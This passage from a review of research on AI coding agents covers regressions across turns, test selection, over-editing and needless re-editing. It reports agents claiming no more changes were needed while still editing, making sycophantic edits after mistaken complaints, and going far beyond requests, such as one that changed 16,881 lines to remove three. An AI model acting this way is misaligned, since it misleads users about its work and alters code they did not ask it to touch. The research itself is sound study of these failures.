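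The labels are somewhat uncertain because an annotator can see that a new check rejects refunds, but not whether the model overlooked the earlier requirement or misjudged what it implied. The percentages are also only a rough guide to how common each problem is. Exactly one eighth of the cases came from turn 1, which suggests that the researchers drew equal numbers from every turn, even though failures were more common at later ones. A faulty check added at turn 2 could also be sampled as a failure at turn 7.

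### Reminding the model or rerunning the tests

Ma and colleagues tested two remedies on DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. Reminders should help a lot if forgetting is the main problem, but running the code to see what broke should help more if the main problem is conflicts.

The recap is a short summary placed before each new request. It says that all earlier requirements still apply and lists the earlier changes, one per line. The line for turn 2 even says to add validation "without rejecting previously valid inputs".

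The verification gate reruns the original tests after each turn. If fewer pass than after the previous turn, the gate rejects the new program and gives the language model one retry. The model gets the number of failed tests, the last program that passed and the current request. The gate keeps the retry if it passes at least as many tests as the rejected program, and otherwise keeps the rejected program. Regressions can therefore get through, whereas the gate in the earlier model of fixing and breaking blocked them all.

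| Model | Remedy | Score at turn 1 | Score at turn 8 | Problems with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 87.6 | 75.8 | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Recap | 91.2 | 80.1 | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gate | 91.1 | 87.9 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Both | 90.5 | 87.0 | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 76.1 | 31.6 | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recap | 76.1 | 35.8 | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gate | 76.1 | 47.3 | 54.8% |
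| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 76.1 | 42.3 | 59.4% |

The gate did much better than the recap for both models, and using both did no better than the gate alone. DeepSeek-V3 set off the gate about once per problem and Llama-3.1-8B more than twice. Llama still lost 28.8 points with the gate, so telling a weak model that it has broken something often isn't enough for it to find a better solution.

The recap reduced the share of problems with a regression for DeepSeek-V3, but it barely changed the average loss. Relative to each run's score at turn 1, the model lost 11.8 points with no remedy, 11.1 with the recap and 3.2 with the gate. The final scores make the recap look more useful than it was because the runs started from different scores. The model's answers varied between runs even at turn 1, before any remedy applied.

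In the researchers' example, the recap at turn 4 lists the changes from turns 2 and 3 but not the original task, which is the only thing the tests check. A recap that repeated the task, with its examples of valid input, might have helped more and would be a fairer test of whether reminders work.

The gate, however, had a large advantage because it used the same tests as the final score. It also gave the model a second attempt and kept whichever attempt passed more tests, which would raise the score somewhat even if the feedback were useless. Since no test checked the later requests, a retry could pass by leaving the new feature out. The results show that a gate can protect behaviour covered by its tests, but not how well it would protect the rest of a program.

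The models are old, the programs are short and the scripted requests don't suit every problem. For example, accepting numbers as text makes sense for a calculator but can conflict with the purpose of a function that compares strings. The size of the losses therefore can't be generalised to current coding agents, but newer models still cause regressions. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), weaker agents tended to miss early requirements, while the strongest more often failed on corrections and regressions.

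### Running the right tests in a whole project

A large project may have thousands of tests, too many to run after every edit, so an agent usually has to choose some of them. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), most systems leave this choice to the language model. The model can miss a regression if it leaves out a relevant test, and it may reject a good patch if it includes an irrelevant one.

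Choosing the tests by analysing the code seems to work better. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to make real projects run faster without changing what they do. The agent could submit up to five versions and learned how fast each one was. In one variant, the harness also identified which tests the change affected, ran only those and reported any failures. The share of correct final patches rose from 91.2% to 96.1% on a set of 102 tasks, and from 80% to 93% on another set of 100.

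The smaller gain may be the better guide to real use, because the researchers scored the first set with hidden tests and the second with existing project tests, which the harness could also run. But caution lowered the share of patches on the first set that were both correct and about as fast as a human expert's, from 33.3% to 24.5%. Adding information about which parts of the program were slow more than made up for this drop.

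A small set of relevant tests can also help an agent fix bugs. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), Chen, Ahmed and colleagues used a model to guess which functions a bug involved, then picked a few existing tests that ran as much of that code as possible. With these tests, one agent solved 186 of 300 issues instead of 170, and another solved 351 of 500 instead of 325.

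In one of their cases, Django, a Python framework for building websites, was storing the wrong record when a query followed several links between database tables. The agent's first fix worked for these queries but broke queries with a single link. With the selected tests, the agent discovered this at step 51 and had a correct fix by step 57. Without them, it noticed the breakage at step 64, spent more than 50 further steps fixing, breaking and undoing things, and ended with a wrong patch.

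But passing tests can also make an agent stop too soon. With the selected tests, one agent failed on 8 issues that it had solved without them, and the other failed on 17. Chen and colleagues found that this happened mainly because the tests covered the general feature but not the specific bug, and the agent treated passing them as proof that it had finished.

In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, a list of which tests belonged to which source files and told it to run the relevant ones. On 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the share of previously passing tests that its patches broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. The share rose to 9.94% when the instructions described a test-first way of working but didn't say which tests to check.

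These averages depend on a few patches that each broke many tests. The list cut the number of broken tests from 562 to 155, but two issues account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures. On one, the original patch broke all 322 tests and the new one broke 12. On the other, the original patch broke all 80, and with the list the agent produced no patch at all. Under the test-first instructions, three patches caused 603 of the 799 failures. The share of patches that broke at least one test was 30.2% without the list and 33.3% with it. The list may help prevent patches that break many tests, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes ordinary regressions rarer.

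Current agents break working behaviour even though they almost always run tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent models series of 20 requests in real Python projects. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, a test that had passed later failed. The agents ran tests before submitting 97% of their changes. Of the changes whose last tests had passed, 8.3% still failed a hidden test, either of the new request or of behaviour that had worked before, compared with 8.6% of all changes. In a separate sample from five models, agents had run the project's own test suite before 85% of failed submissions and 80% of successful ones.

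The reason running tests doesn't do more to protect old features is fairly clear. When an agent's first failure in a series was a regression, it had usually broken behaviour it added for an earlier request. The tests for those requests were hidden, so the agent could run every test in the project and still miss the regression.

One of the cases that Cuadron and Gupta traced is close to a semantic collision. In a library for building command-line programs, GPT-5.6 added three labels that a programmer can put on a function. Two of them described a command's inputs, and either one alone registered the function as a command. The next request, in a new session, was to make the labels work together. GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve, but concluded that there was none because the labels had only just been added. It redesigned them so that the two input labels no longer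 registered a command by themselves. The 41 visible tests for that part of the library passed, as did the hidden test for the new request, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed.

The type of work probably also affects the risk. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) compared code changes submitted by agents and by people, and found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of the agents' work and 7.40% of the humans'. For refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, the agents' rate was higher, at 6.72% compared with 4.36% for people. Refactoring at turn 6 did almost no harm in the eight-request experiment, but the model was rewriting one short program in full, and the researchers adapted the tests to the new structure. In a real project, other files may depend on the old structure, and the agent has to find and update them itself.

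## How much of an agent's change the task did not need

In the expense tracker, the agent swapped the database library and rewrote the date code, though the user asked for neither. The program still worked, but any extra edit may contain a fault that no test covers. Changing more of a program than the request requires is called over-editing.

It can be hard to tell what a request requires. One practical method is to undo part of the change and check whether the program still does what the user asked. If it does, that part was unneeded. This method gives a clear answer in each of the cases below, though a user would sometimes disagree with it.

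| Edit | Result of undoing only this edit | Is it over-editing? |
|---|---|---|
| A new test for the requested feature | The feature still works | Usually not, since many users want the test |
| A renamed variable | The program still works | Yes, though a mild case |
| A guard against an input that never occurs | The program still works | Yes, and it does harm if the input turns out to be valid, like the refunds in the previous section |
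| A refactoring that the fix builds on | The fix stops working | Not by this method, but a simpler fix might have made the refactoring unnecessary |

The last case shows that the method can't detect when a completely different patch would have been shorter, because it evaluates each edit against the rest of the patch as the agent wrote it.

### Repairs with a known smallest fix

Researchers can avoid this limit by creating the fault themselves. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults into each of 400 short, working Python functions and asked models to repair them. Reversing the faults gives a known small fix, which changes a single token in half of the functions and at most two lines in any of them.

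They measured over-editing as

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the faulty function, G the correct one and M the model's repair. The distance d is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If every version has 100 tokens, the known fix changes one and the model changes 21, the excess is 0.20. The average for leading models was 0.195.

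Fixing an off-by-one error in one function required changing a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks, type conversions and code for resampling curves. Both its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests.

Zhu and colleagues examined 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task again in a new way instead of patching the old code, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. Difficulty doesn't explain the excess, since faults in the limits of a list slice were among the easiest to repair, with 87.4% of repairs passing, but led to the largest excess, 0.353. When a reviewer checked 100 of these large repairs, about 18% of the clear cases were valid alternative fixes.

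In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured precision, which is roughly the share of a model's changed lines that were necessary. If a repair changes five lines and only one change was necessary, its precision is 20%. They put up to four single-line faults into each program and told the models to change as little as possible.

| Model | Repairs that passed the tests | Precision |
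|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% |

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex passed about equally often, so a benchmark that only runs tests would rate them about the same. All the scores are somewhat low because Chai and colleagues had removed the programs that nearly every model repaired perfectly, about a quarter of the total. In a second test with longer faults, GPT-5.5 passed more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% against 75.8%) but was less precise (60.9% against 77.8%).

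With up to three attempts, models repaired more programs, but the precision of their edits stayed about the same or fell, even when the models received the test results. A later attempt may therefore succeed by changing more of the program.

### Why patch size is not enough

The smallest fix for an issue in a real project isn't known, so the obvious substitute is the developer's patch for the same issue. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared patches from 28 repair systems with developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified. Successful patches from the median system changed 121.78% more lines than the developers' patches. The excess was larger for systems that revise their patches repeatedly (406%) than for those that don't (96%).

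These averages partly reflect leftover files. One system's patches changed about 150 times as many lines as the developers' patches, but 320 of its 341 successful patches also contained test or bug-reproduction files. Luo and colleagues compared finished systems that differ in many ways, so something other than repeated revision may have made the patches larger.

The size of a patch doesn't show how much of it the task needed. A patch twice as long as the developer's might contain a needless rewrite or a useful set of tests.

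### Undoing a patch one block at a time

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, applied the undo method to 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, all running in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. Of these patches, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. The method has five steps:

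1. Replay the run. Starting from the original files, a program repeats the agent's recorded edits in order and notes which step last wrote each line.
2. Split the final patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one unit.
3. Undo one unit and leave the rest of the patch in place.
4. Rerun the task's tests. If any test fails, the unit was needed. If they all pass, it was unneeded. Then restore the unit and try the next one.
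5. Trace each unneeded unit to the step that wrote it. A language model labels the purpose of that step, such as debugging, writing the fix or revising it.

The score for a patch is its necessity precision:

NP = needed units / all units

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function that reads dates. Given empty text, it should return nothing, but it stops with an error. The agent's patch has four units:

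| Unit | Purpose of the step | Tests after undoing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check on the input's type | Debugging | Pass | Unneeded |
| A line that logs debugging information | Debugging | Pass | Unneeded |
| Code that handles empty text | Writing the fix | Fail | Needed |
| A renamed variable | Revising the fix | Pass | Unneeded |

One unit in four is needed, so NP = 1/4 = 0.25.

The main results count only units of program code. SWE-bench Verified restores the original test files before scoring, so undoing a test that the agent added can't affect the result.

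Undoing units one at a time can give misleading results. If an agent renames a variable in two separate blocks, undoing either change leaves the names mismatched and the program fails, so both count as needed even if the task didn't require the rename. If two guards do the same job, each counts as unneeded because the other still works. A successful patch with only one code unit always scores 1, and such patches make up 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's patches and half of the developers'.

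### What the extra edits were

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, similar to what Luo and colleagues had found. Excluding test files, the ratio was 1.09. Goel and colleagues then counted every unneeded unit and every test edit as "extra". Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%.

Many of the added tests were useful. When the researchers put 1,962 small artificial faults into the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them. The existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. Counting the agents' tests as over-editing would penalise agents for work that many developers want.

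Agents had an average score of 0.887 for code, so by this measure about 11% of the code units in an average agent patch were unneeded. Developers averaged 0.864 on the same issues. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more.

Most of the unneeded code still affected the program's behavior. For 3,559 of the unneeded units, a language model wrote short scripts that called the changed code, and the researchers ran the scripts with and without each unit. The results differed for 89% of the units. A typical unit might raise or suppress an error on an input that no test covers, so a reviewer can't assume this code is harmless.

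These scripts also made a stricter check possible. A unit might look unneeded only because the tests are incomplete, so Goel and colleagues ran the same scripts on the developer's patch. If it behaved like the agent's full patch, and not like the version without the unit, they counted the unit as needed. This reversed the comparison with developers:

| What counts as needed | Agents | Developers |
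|---|---|---|
| A test fails without the unit | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| A test fails, or the unit matches the developer's behaviour | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| A test fails, or behaviour changes in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The reversal partly results from how the stricter check works. A developer's patch always matches its own behaviour, so any developer unit that changes behaviour counts as needed, while an agent's unit counts only if the developer happened to make the same choice. This is why the developers' score is the same in the last two rows. The data don't show whether agents or developers over-edit more.

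The stricter check is more informative about the agents' patches alone. For 44.6% of the unneeded units that the scripts tested, removing the unit made the agent's patch behave like the developer's version, so the unit had changed behaviour in a way that the developer had not. No human reviewers have yet judged whether they would want such code removed.

### Longer tasks and stronger models

DeepSWE tasks involve adding new features, and the patches have about six times as many units. Code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests 26%. The average code score was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers, so about a fifth of the code was not needed to pass the tests. Since the developers' patches scored about the same, much of this code may serve behavior the tests don't check.

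On SWE-bench Verified, a model's success rate was almost unrelated to how much unneeded code it left. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 80.6% and 81.4% of the issues, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of −0.59 between success and necessity. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49.6% of the tasks with a necessity score of 0.866, while GPT-6.1 Sol solved 68.1% with a score of 0.767. Choosing the most capable model may therefore not reduce over-editing on large features.

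### Refactorings mixed into a fix

Unrequested refactoring can be the most disruptive kind of over-editing. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to remove three lines of unused code from a real project but changed 16,881 lines in 89 files.

Such cases are not typical. Tian and colleagues examined 3,691 patches that older models had written for 128 Java issues that were not mainly about refactoring. The agents' patches included at least one refactoring 21.43% of the time, compared with 36.72% for the developers' patches. In about half of the cases where an agent refactored, the developer had also refactored while fixing the same issue, which suggests that some fixes need it.

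Patches with refactorings were less likely to compile, even after the researchers controlled for patch size and task difficulty, and were no more likely to solve the issue. Tian and colleagues then had a language model assess each refactoring and remove or repair any that looked unnecessary or unsafe. The share of patches that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%, but only 2.79% of the previously unsolved issues passed all their tests.

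### Over-editing without context drift

Context drift can't explain the over-editing in the function repairs, because the models received one short function and one request, with no earlier turns or compaction.

The agent runs also suggest that drift is not the main cause. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83% of the unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified, and steps that revised it produced another 11%. Debugging steps produced only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units, so forgotten experiments were rarely the cause. About 25% of the code units from fixing steps were unneeded, compared with 29% from revising steps. (Both rates exceed the 11% average because pooling the units gives large patches more weight.) If agents lost track of the task as they worked, the rate would probably be much higher for revisions than for first fixes.

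Most of the unneeded code was already there when the agent's own tests first passed. Among patches the agent kept editing afterward, the average score was 0.710 when those tests first passed and 0.700 at the end.

The harness also made little difference. On tasks that the same three models solved in both harnesses, the average score was 0.926 in Claude Code and 0.923 in Copilot CLI. Harnesses manage context differently, so the scores would probably differ more if context management caused most of the problem.

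Training is a more likely cause. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, trained small models to repair programs, using two kinds of reward. One depended only on whether the repair passed the tests. The other also favoured smaller edits once the model was repairing a given program reliably. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on Python:

| Training | Correct repairs | Correct repairs no larger than the reference fix |
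|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.3% | 60.7% |
| Reward for passing tests | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Reward for passing tests with small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% |

Rewarding the model only for success made it slightly better at repairing code but considerably worse at leaving correct code alone. The effect was larger in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, where the share of small, correct repairs fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. A reward based on tests does not penalize unnecessary changes. Leading models may over-edit for the same reason, but Ke and colleagues tested only two small models.

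These results don't rule out drift in long sessions as an additional cause. Each agent run handled a single task, and Goel and colleagues didn't compare runs with and without compaction or track how unneeded code varied with context length. They also studied only successful patches. But their results show that agents over-edit even without a long series of requests.

### Asking for smaller edits

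The simplest remedy is to tell the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. When Zhu and colleagues added this instruction, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell most in the models that had over-edited most, such as GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, where it went from 0.299 to 0.159.

Chai and colleagues found the same dependence on wording. When they removed the instruction, none of the models they tested reached 60% precision, and GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20%.

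The evidence from whole projects is less encouraging. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, systems explicitly instructed to keep patches small wrote patches 209% larger than the developers' own, while systems without that instruction wrote patches 191% larger. The instruction may have been added to systems that already wrote large patches, so the comparison doesn't show that it is useless. The function repairs are a better test because only the instruction changed, but they don't show how well it works across many files.

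Training can make the preference for small edits more lasting. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of minimal fixes, and it repaired 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of fault but only 45.8% with new kinds. With reinforcement learning that rewarded working repairs with few extra edits, the model repaired 78.2% of programs with new kinds of fault, with an average excess of 0.050, and kept its general coding ability. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead marked which tokens to preserve in the training examples. Compared with ordinary training on examples, this cut the average edit distance by up to 32.6% and raised the share of successful repairs.

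### Removing unneeded code afterwards

A harness can also clean up a finished patch. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on SWE-bench Verified. In a self-audit, the model that wrote the patch, or a close relative, had to justify every block and drop those it couldn't justify. In pruning, a program undid each block in turn and left it out if the available tests still passed. The table uses the stricter check to decide which code was unneeded:

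| Method | Unneeded code removed | Removed code that was unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with those and the project's existing tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning finds nearly twice as much unneeded code as the self-audit, but breaks about one patch in nine even with the larger set of tests. It was also possible for only 2,495 patches, because the other runs had no suitable test command or had tests that didn't pass reliably.

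Most of the wrongly removed code implemented behaviour that no available test covered. In the expense tracker, pruning after the first turn could have deleted the export button, since the program would still pass every test without it. In a self-audit, the model should be less likely to make that mistake because it can see that the user asked for the button.

Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to shorten patches. Across four repair systems, it reduced the patches from an average of 242% longer than the developers' to 4% longer. A more cautious version kept the shortened patch only if it passed the benchmark's tests. Its patches were 19% longer than the developers', and each system solved between 23 and 42 more issues. Those gains partly reflect a second chance at failed issues, and an ordinary user wouldn't have the benchmark's tests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just asked to shorten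 the patches, each system solved between 29 and 44 fewer issues.

### When a reviewing agent widens the task

Another option is to have a second agent review the work, but a reviewer can also suggest further changes. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a set-up in which one agent reviews the coding agent's plan or code and another challenges the review. On SWE-bench Verified, the set-up solved 75.2% of the issues, compared with 71.6% for the coding agent alone, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

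In one case, the issue asked for a new option when writing tables in one text format. Without review, the coding agent solved it with a 24-line patch. With review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the table-reading function separately, and the challenger didn't reject the question as outside the task. The coding agent then added a new reading function and removed an existing setting, and the resulting 32-line patch failed the hidden tests.

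Qiu and Gill blame the wider scope for the failure, but they don't report testing this by undoing the additions. Whether the request for an option for writing tables also required it to work when reading them back is a matter of judgement.

Review had the opposite effect on an issue in Matplotlib, a charting library, in which clearing a chart also deleted some of its display settings. Two set-ups without this kind of exchange wrote patches of 45 and 50 lines that restored the settings afterwards, and both failed. The challenger pointed the agent to the code that deleted the settings, and a patch of about 20 lines passed.

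## Editing when nothing needs to change

A session converges only if the agent stops editing once the work is finished. The previous section covered unneeded edits made as part of a required change. Agents also edit when they should change nothing, for example because the code is already good or somebody has already fixed the bug.

### Ten requests to refactor clean code

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked Codex and Claude Code to refactor each of 60 small Java projects ten times in a row. They chose code that left little to improve. Fifty of the projects were textbook algorithms, each in a single file of 13 to 229 lines, and the other ten were top-graded student assignments with roughly 16 to 34 files each. The experiment used five models and took 3,000 turns in total.

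A language model played the user. Its prompts could request more refactoring but couldn't specify what to change, where, why or how. All ten requests came in one session, so the agent could see its earlier edits and replies. The researchers thought a good agent would either decline at once or make one clean-up pass and then stop.

They measured the size of each turn's edit relative to the original project:

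c_t = (lines added, deleted or modified in turn t) / (lines in the original project)

If t* is the first turn in which the agent changes nothing, the first two signals are

churn before the first stop: S₁ = c_1 + … + c_t*

editing after the first stop: S₂ = c_(t*+1) + … + c_10

An agent that never stops gets t* = 10. Suppose an agent works on a 100-line program and changes 80 lines in turn 1, 40 in turn 2, none in turn 3, 30 in turn 4 and none after that. Then S₁ = 1.2 and S₂ = 0.3.

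The other four signals look for contradictions and repeated work. "Elements" here are named parts of the program, such as methods and classes.

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| S₃: editing despite a stop claim | Of the turns in which the agent says that no more changes are needed, the share in which it edits anyway |
| S₄: rollback | How many elements the agent adds and later removes |
| S₅: re-creation | How many elements disappear and later come back |
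| S₆: repeated editing | The average share of a turn's changed elements that the agent had already changed in an earlier turn |

### What the agents did

Only 454 of the 3,000 turns ended without an edit. On the algorithm programs, the averages were:

| Model | First turn without an edit | Churn before it (S₁) | Edits despite a stop claim (S₃) | Own additions later removed (S₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
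| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 24.3% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 | 36.0% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 | 4.0% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 | 4.0% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 31.0 | 16.0% | 13.0 |

GPT-5.4 changed 31 times as many lines as the original program contained. The ratio is high partly because the programs were tiny. Adding 40 lines to a 13-line file gives a ratio of about three. On the student assignments, which had 1,395 to 2,065 lines, S₁ ranged from 0.47 for Opus 4.8 to 0.88 for GPT-5.4.

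Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithm programs but edited the most afterwards, with an S₂ of 6.7 compared with 1.4 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for GPT-5.5. This comparison is slightly biased against Opus, because a model that stops at turn 3 receives seven more requests, while one that never stops receives none. Adding S₁ and S₂ avoids this problem and gives totals of about 16 for Opus and 10 for each of the other two models, so stopping early didn't reduce the overall amount of editing.

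The most striking result, an S₃ of 71.7% for Opus on the student assignments, is also one of the least certain. The researchers identified stop claims with a keyword search, which they tested by checking whether it picked out the turns without edits. A flagged turn that did contain an edit counted as a false alarm in that test, but as a contradiction by the agent in S₃. In some of these turns, the agent may have meant only that the code was nearly finished.

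Agents also undid their own work. For each algorithm program, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 elements that it had added itself. Agents restored deleted elements less often, at 1.32 per program for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.02 for each Claude model. Between 23% and 26% of the GPT models' edits returned to elements they had already changed, compared with 4% for Opus, which spread its changes more widely.

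Most of the improvement in quality came in the first turn. Standard analysis tools rated the code easier to follow and maintain after that turn, and then the scores levelled off. Meanwhile, the programs kept growing, and their classes became more dependent on one another. Opus added about 42 elements per algorithm program and deleted about seven.

Jiang and colleagues then varied the set-up in three ways:

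- **Reasoning effort.** GPT-5.5 refactored a binary search program ten times at each of five effort settings. It made substantial edits at every setting, and higher effort led to more rollback and re-creation.
- **Prompt style.** With the bare prompt "refactor", agents were often unsure what the user wanted, and some recognised that they were in a test. When a simulated expert gave concrete directions, churn before the first stop went up. That is hardly surprising, since the expert was asking for specific changes.
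- **Project size.** In large open-source projects such as Elasticsearch and Spring Boot, the edits were smaller relative to the project, but a single turn could still change thousands of lines.

### Whether the agents were right to comply

The user asked for edits ten times, and a request to refactor further has no end point, so an agent that kept editing was arguably doing its job. The experiment therefore shows that agents don't set a stopping point when the user leaves one out, but it doesn't show that they would ignore one the user gave them.

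This objection works well against S₁, because taste in code varies and the analysis tools can't detect every improvement. It works less well against S₄ and S₅, because a user who wants cleaner code gains little when the agent adds a method in turn 3 and deletes it in turn 6. An agent can also take the request seriously without editing, by asking what the user wants to improve. The agents did this in 275 of the 454 turns without an edit.

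Jiang and colleagues describe their user as a worst case, someone who doesn't read the code closely and keeps asking for more. They didn't test whether the final programs still worked, so their results measure the amount of needless change but not the damage it did.

### Refactoring that settles down

Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, report what looks like the opposite result. They asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 Java files more readable, then repeated the request on each result, for five rounds in total. The share of lines that stayed the same was 45% in the first round and rose to 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four.

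The two experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In both, the first pass made most of the useful changes, and later passes kept making edits. If 8% of a program's lines are still changing in round five, it is settling down by Peitek and colleagues' measure but hasn't stopped by Jiang and colleagues', which counts any changed line as an edit. The amount of change is also similar for reasonably sized programs. Over the five rounds, the changes add up to roughly 1.1 times the length of the program, not far above the 0.47 to 0.88 for the student assignments. Only the tiny algorithm programs had far higher ratios.

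An important difference between the set-ups is that Peitek and colleagues sent every request separately, with no record of earlier rounds. Neither context drift nor pressure from an insistent user can therefore explain why GPT-5.1 kept changing the file.

The wording of the request affected whether the code stopped changing. When the prompt emphasised variable and method names, the model kept renaming them, affecting about 20% of lines in later rounds, and sometimes went back to a name it had used before. When the prompt emphasised comments, most changes came in the first round. The model seems to keep changing its answer when many answers are equally good, much as it does when the choice of library is left open.

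Peitek and colleagues also started from altered copies of the files, with the comments removed or the names made meaningless, and concluded that the model moves all of them towards a common version. The evidence for this is weaker, because each copy settled on a somewhat different program. The original files and the copies without comments contained the same code, but their similarity fell from 0.98 to about 0.87. The similarity between pairs with different names rose only from 0.85 to 0.87.

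Repeated refactoring did little damage to the code. On the 154 files with usable tests, the share of tests that passed fell by less than 1% per round. The failures mostly involved unusual cases such as empty input.

### Fixing bugs that are already fixed

A bug report gives the agent a clearer goal than "refactor this", and a clear reason to stop if the bug is gone. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each project and then gave the agent the original bug report, so the right response was to leave the code unchanged. Edits to tests, comments and documentation didn't count against the agent.

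Across five models, agents changed the program in 35% to 65% of cases. The rate depended heavily on the instructions:

| Instructions | Needless edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needless edits, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

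Sonnet often edited the code even after finding that the bug no longer existed. When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs and made needless edits in 34.5%. Adding the option of changing nothing barely affected recognition (81.0%) but cut needless edits to 19.5%. Another language model labelled the runs, with moderate accuracy. More reasoning made no significant difference.

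Many of these edits match the complaint that agents change unrelated code. When Sonnet edited the program needlessly, it fixed a different, similar problem in 87.1% of runs. In 47.1%, it made a change that didn't affect how the program worked. Each run was a single request in a new session, so a long conversation can't be the cause. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that training is the cause, because the tasks used to train coding agents nearly always require a change.

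Telling agents that they may leave code unchanged can also lead them to leave broken code unchanged. In a second test, the researchers applied an incorrect fix to 150 of the projects, so the programs still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the instruction that had worked best in the first test, those figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Sonnet edited broken programs slightly less often than correct ones. These 150 issues were harder, so the two sets aren't fully comparable, but the agents were clearly poor at judging whether a fix was complete.

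Complaints from users create the same dilemma. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints about working code. Simple rules to stand firm made one model ignore 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. It worked better to have the agent record, before replying, which claims about the code it had tested. This lowered the rate of unnecessary edits to between 23% and 50%, and the model that had ignored valid reports tried to fix all 11 of them.

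### Correct patches that the agent loses

Sometimes an agent reaches a correct solution during a run and then edits it away. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, looked for such cases with TRAJEVAL, a method that compares each stage of a run with the developer's patch. For the editing stage, the main measure is

recall = (functions changed in both patches) / (functions changed in the developer's patch)

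A failed run counts as having edited the right place but written the wrong code if it found the right files and functions and had a recall of at least one half.

Among the five stronger models, this type made up 60% to 69% of failures on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. But on PolyBench, a set of tasks in four programming languages, it made up only 21% to 33% in one of those harnesses, and agents more often failed to find the right file or function. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) also found that agents can succeed with only an approximate location, and that success depends on how they gather context and whether they abandon unproductive searches.

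Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 failures in which the agent had edited the right place. In 266 of them, the agent edited the correct file at least three times, but none of those edits survived. In another 97, it wrote an edit that shared more than half of its tokens with the developer's patch, then later overwrote or damaged that edit.

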